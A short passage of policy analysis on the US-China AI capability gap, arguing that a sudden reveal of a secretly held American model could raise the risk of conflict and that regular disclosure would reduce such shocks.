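The visible errors in 2026 were mostly underestimates, with commentators in both countries often describing a smaller gap than most tests measured. If both governments shared these views, they would be more likely to race too hard than to fight. The danger of attack could still rise quickly if Beijing suddenly discovered that it was much further behind than it thought, for example because an American company revealed a powerful model it had kept secret for a year. Regular disclosure would give Chinese leaders time to adjust and make a single announcement less likely to shock them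 as Sputnik shocked Washington.
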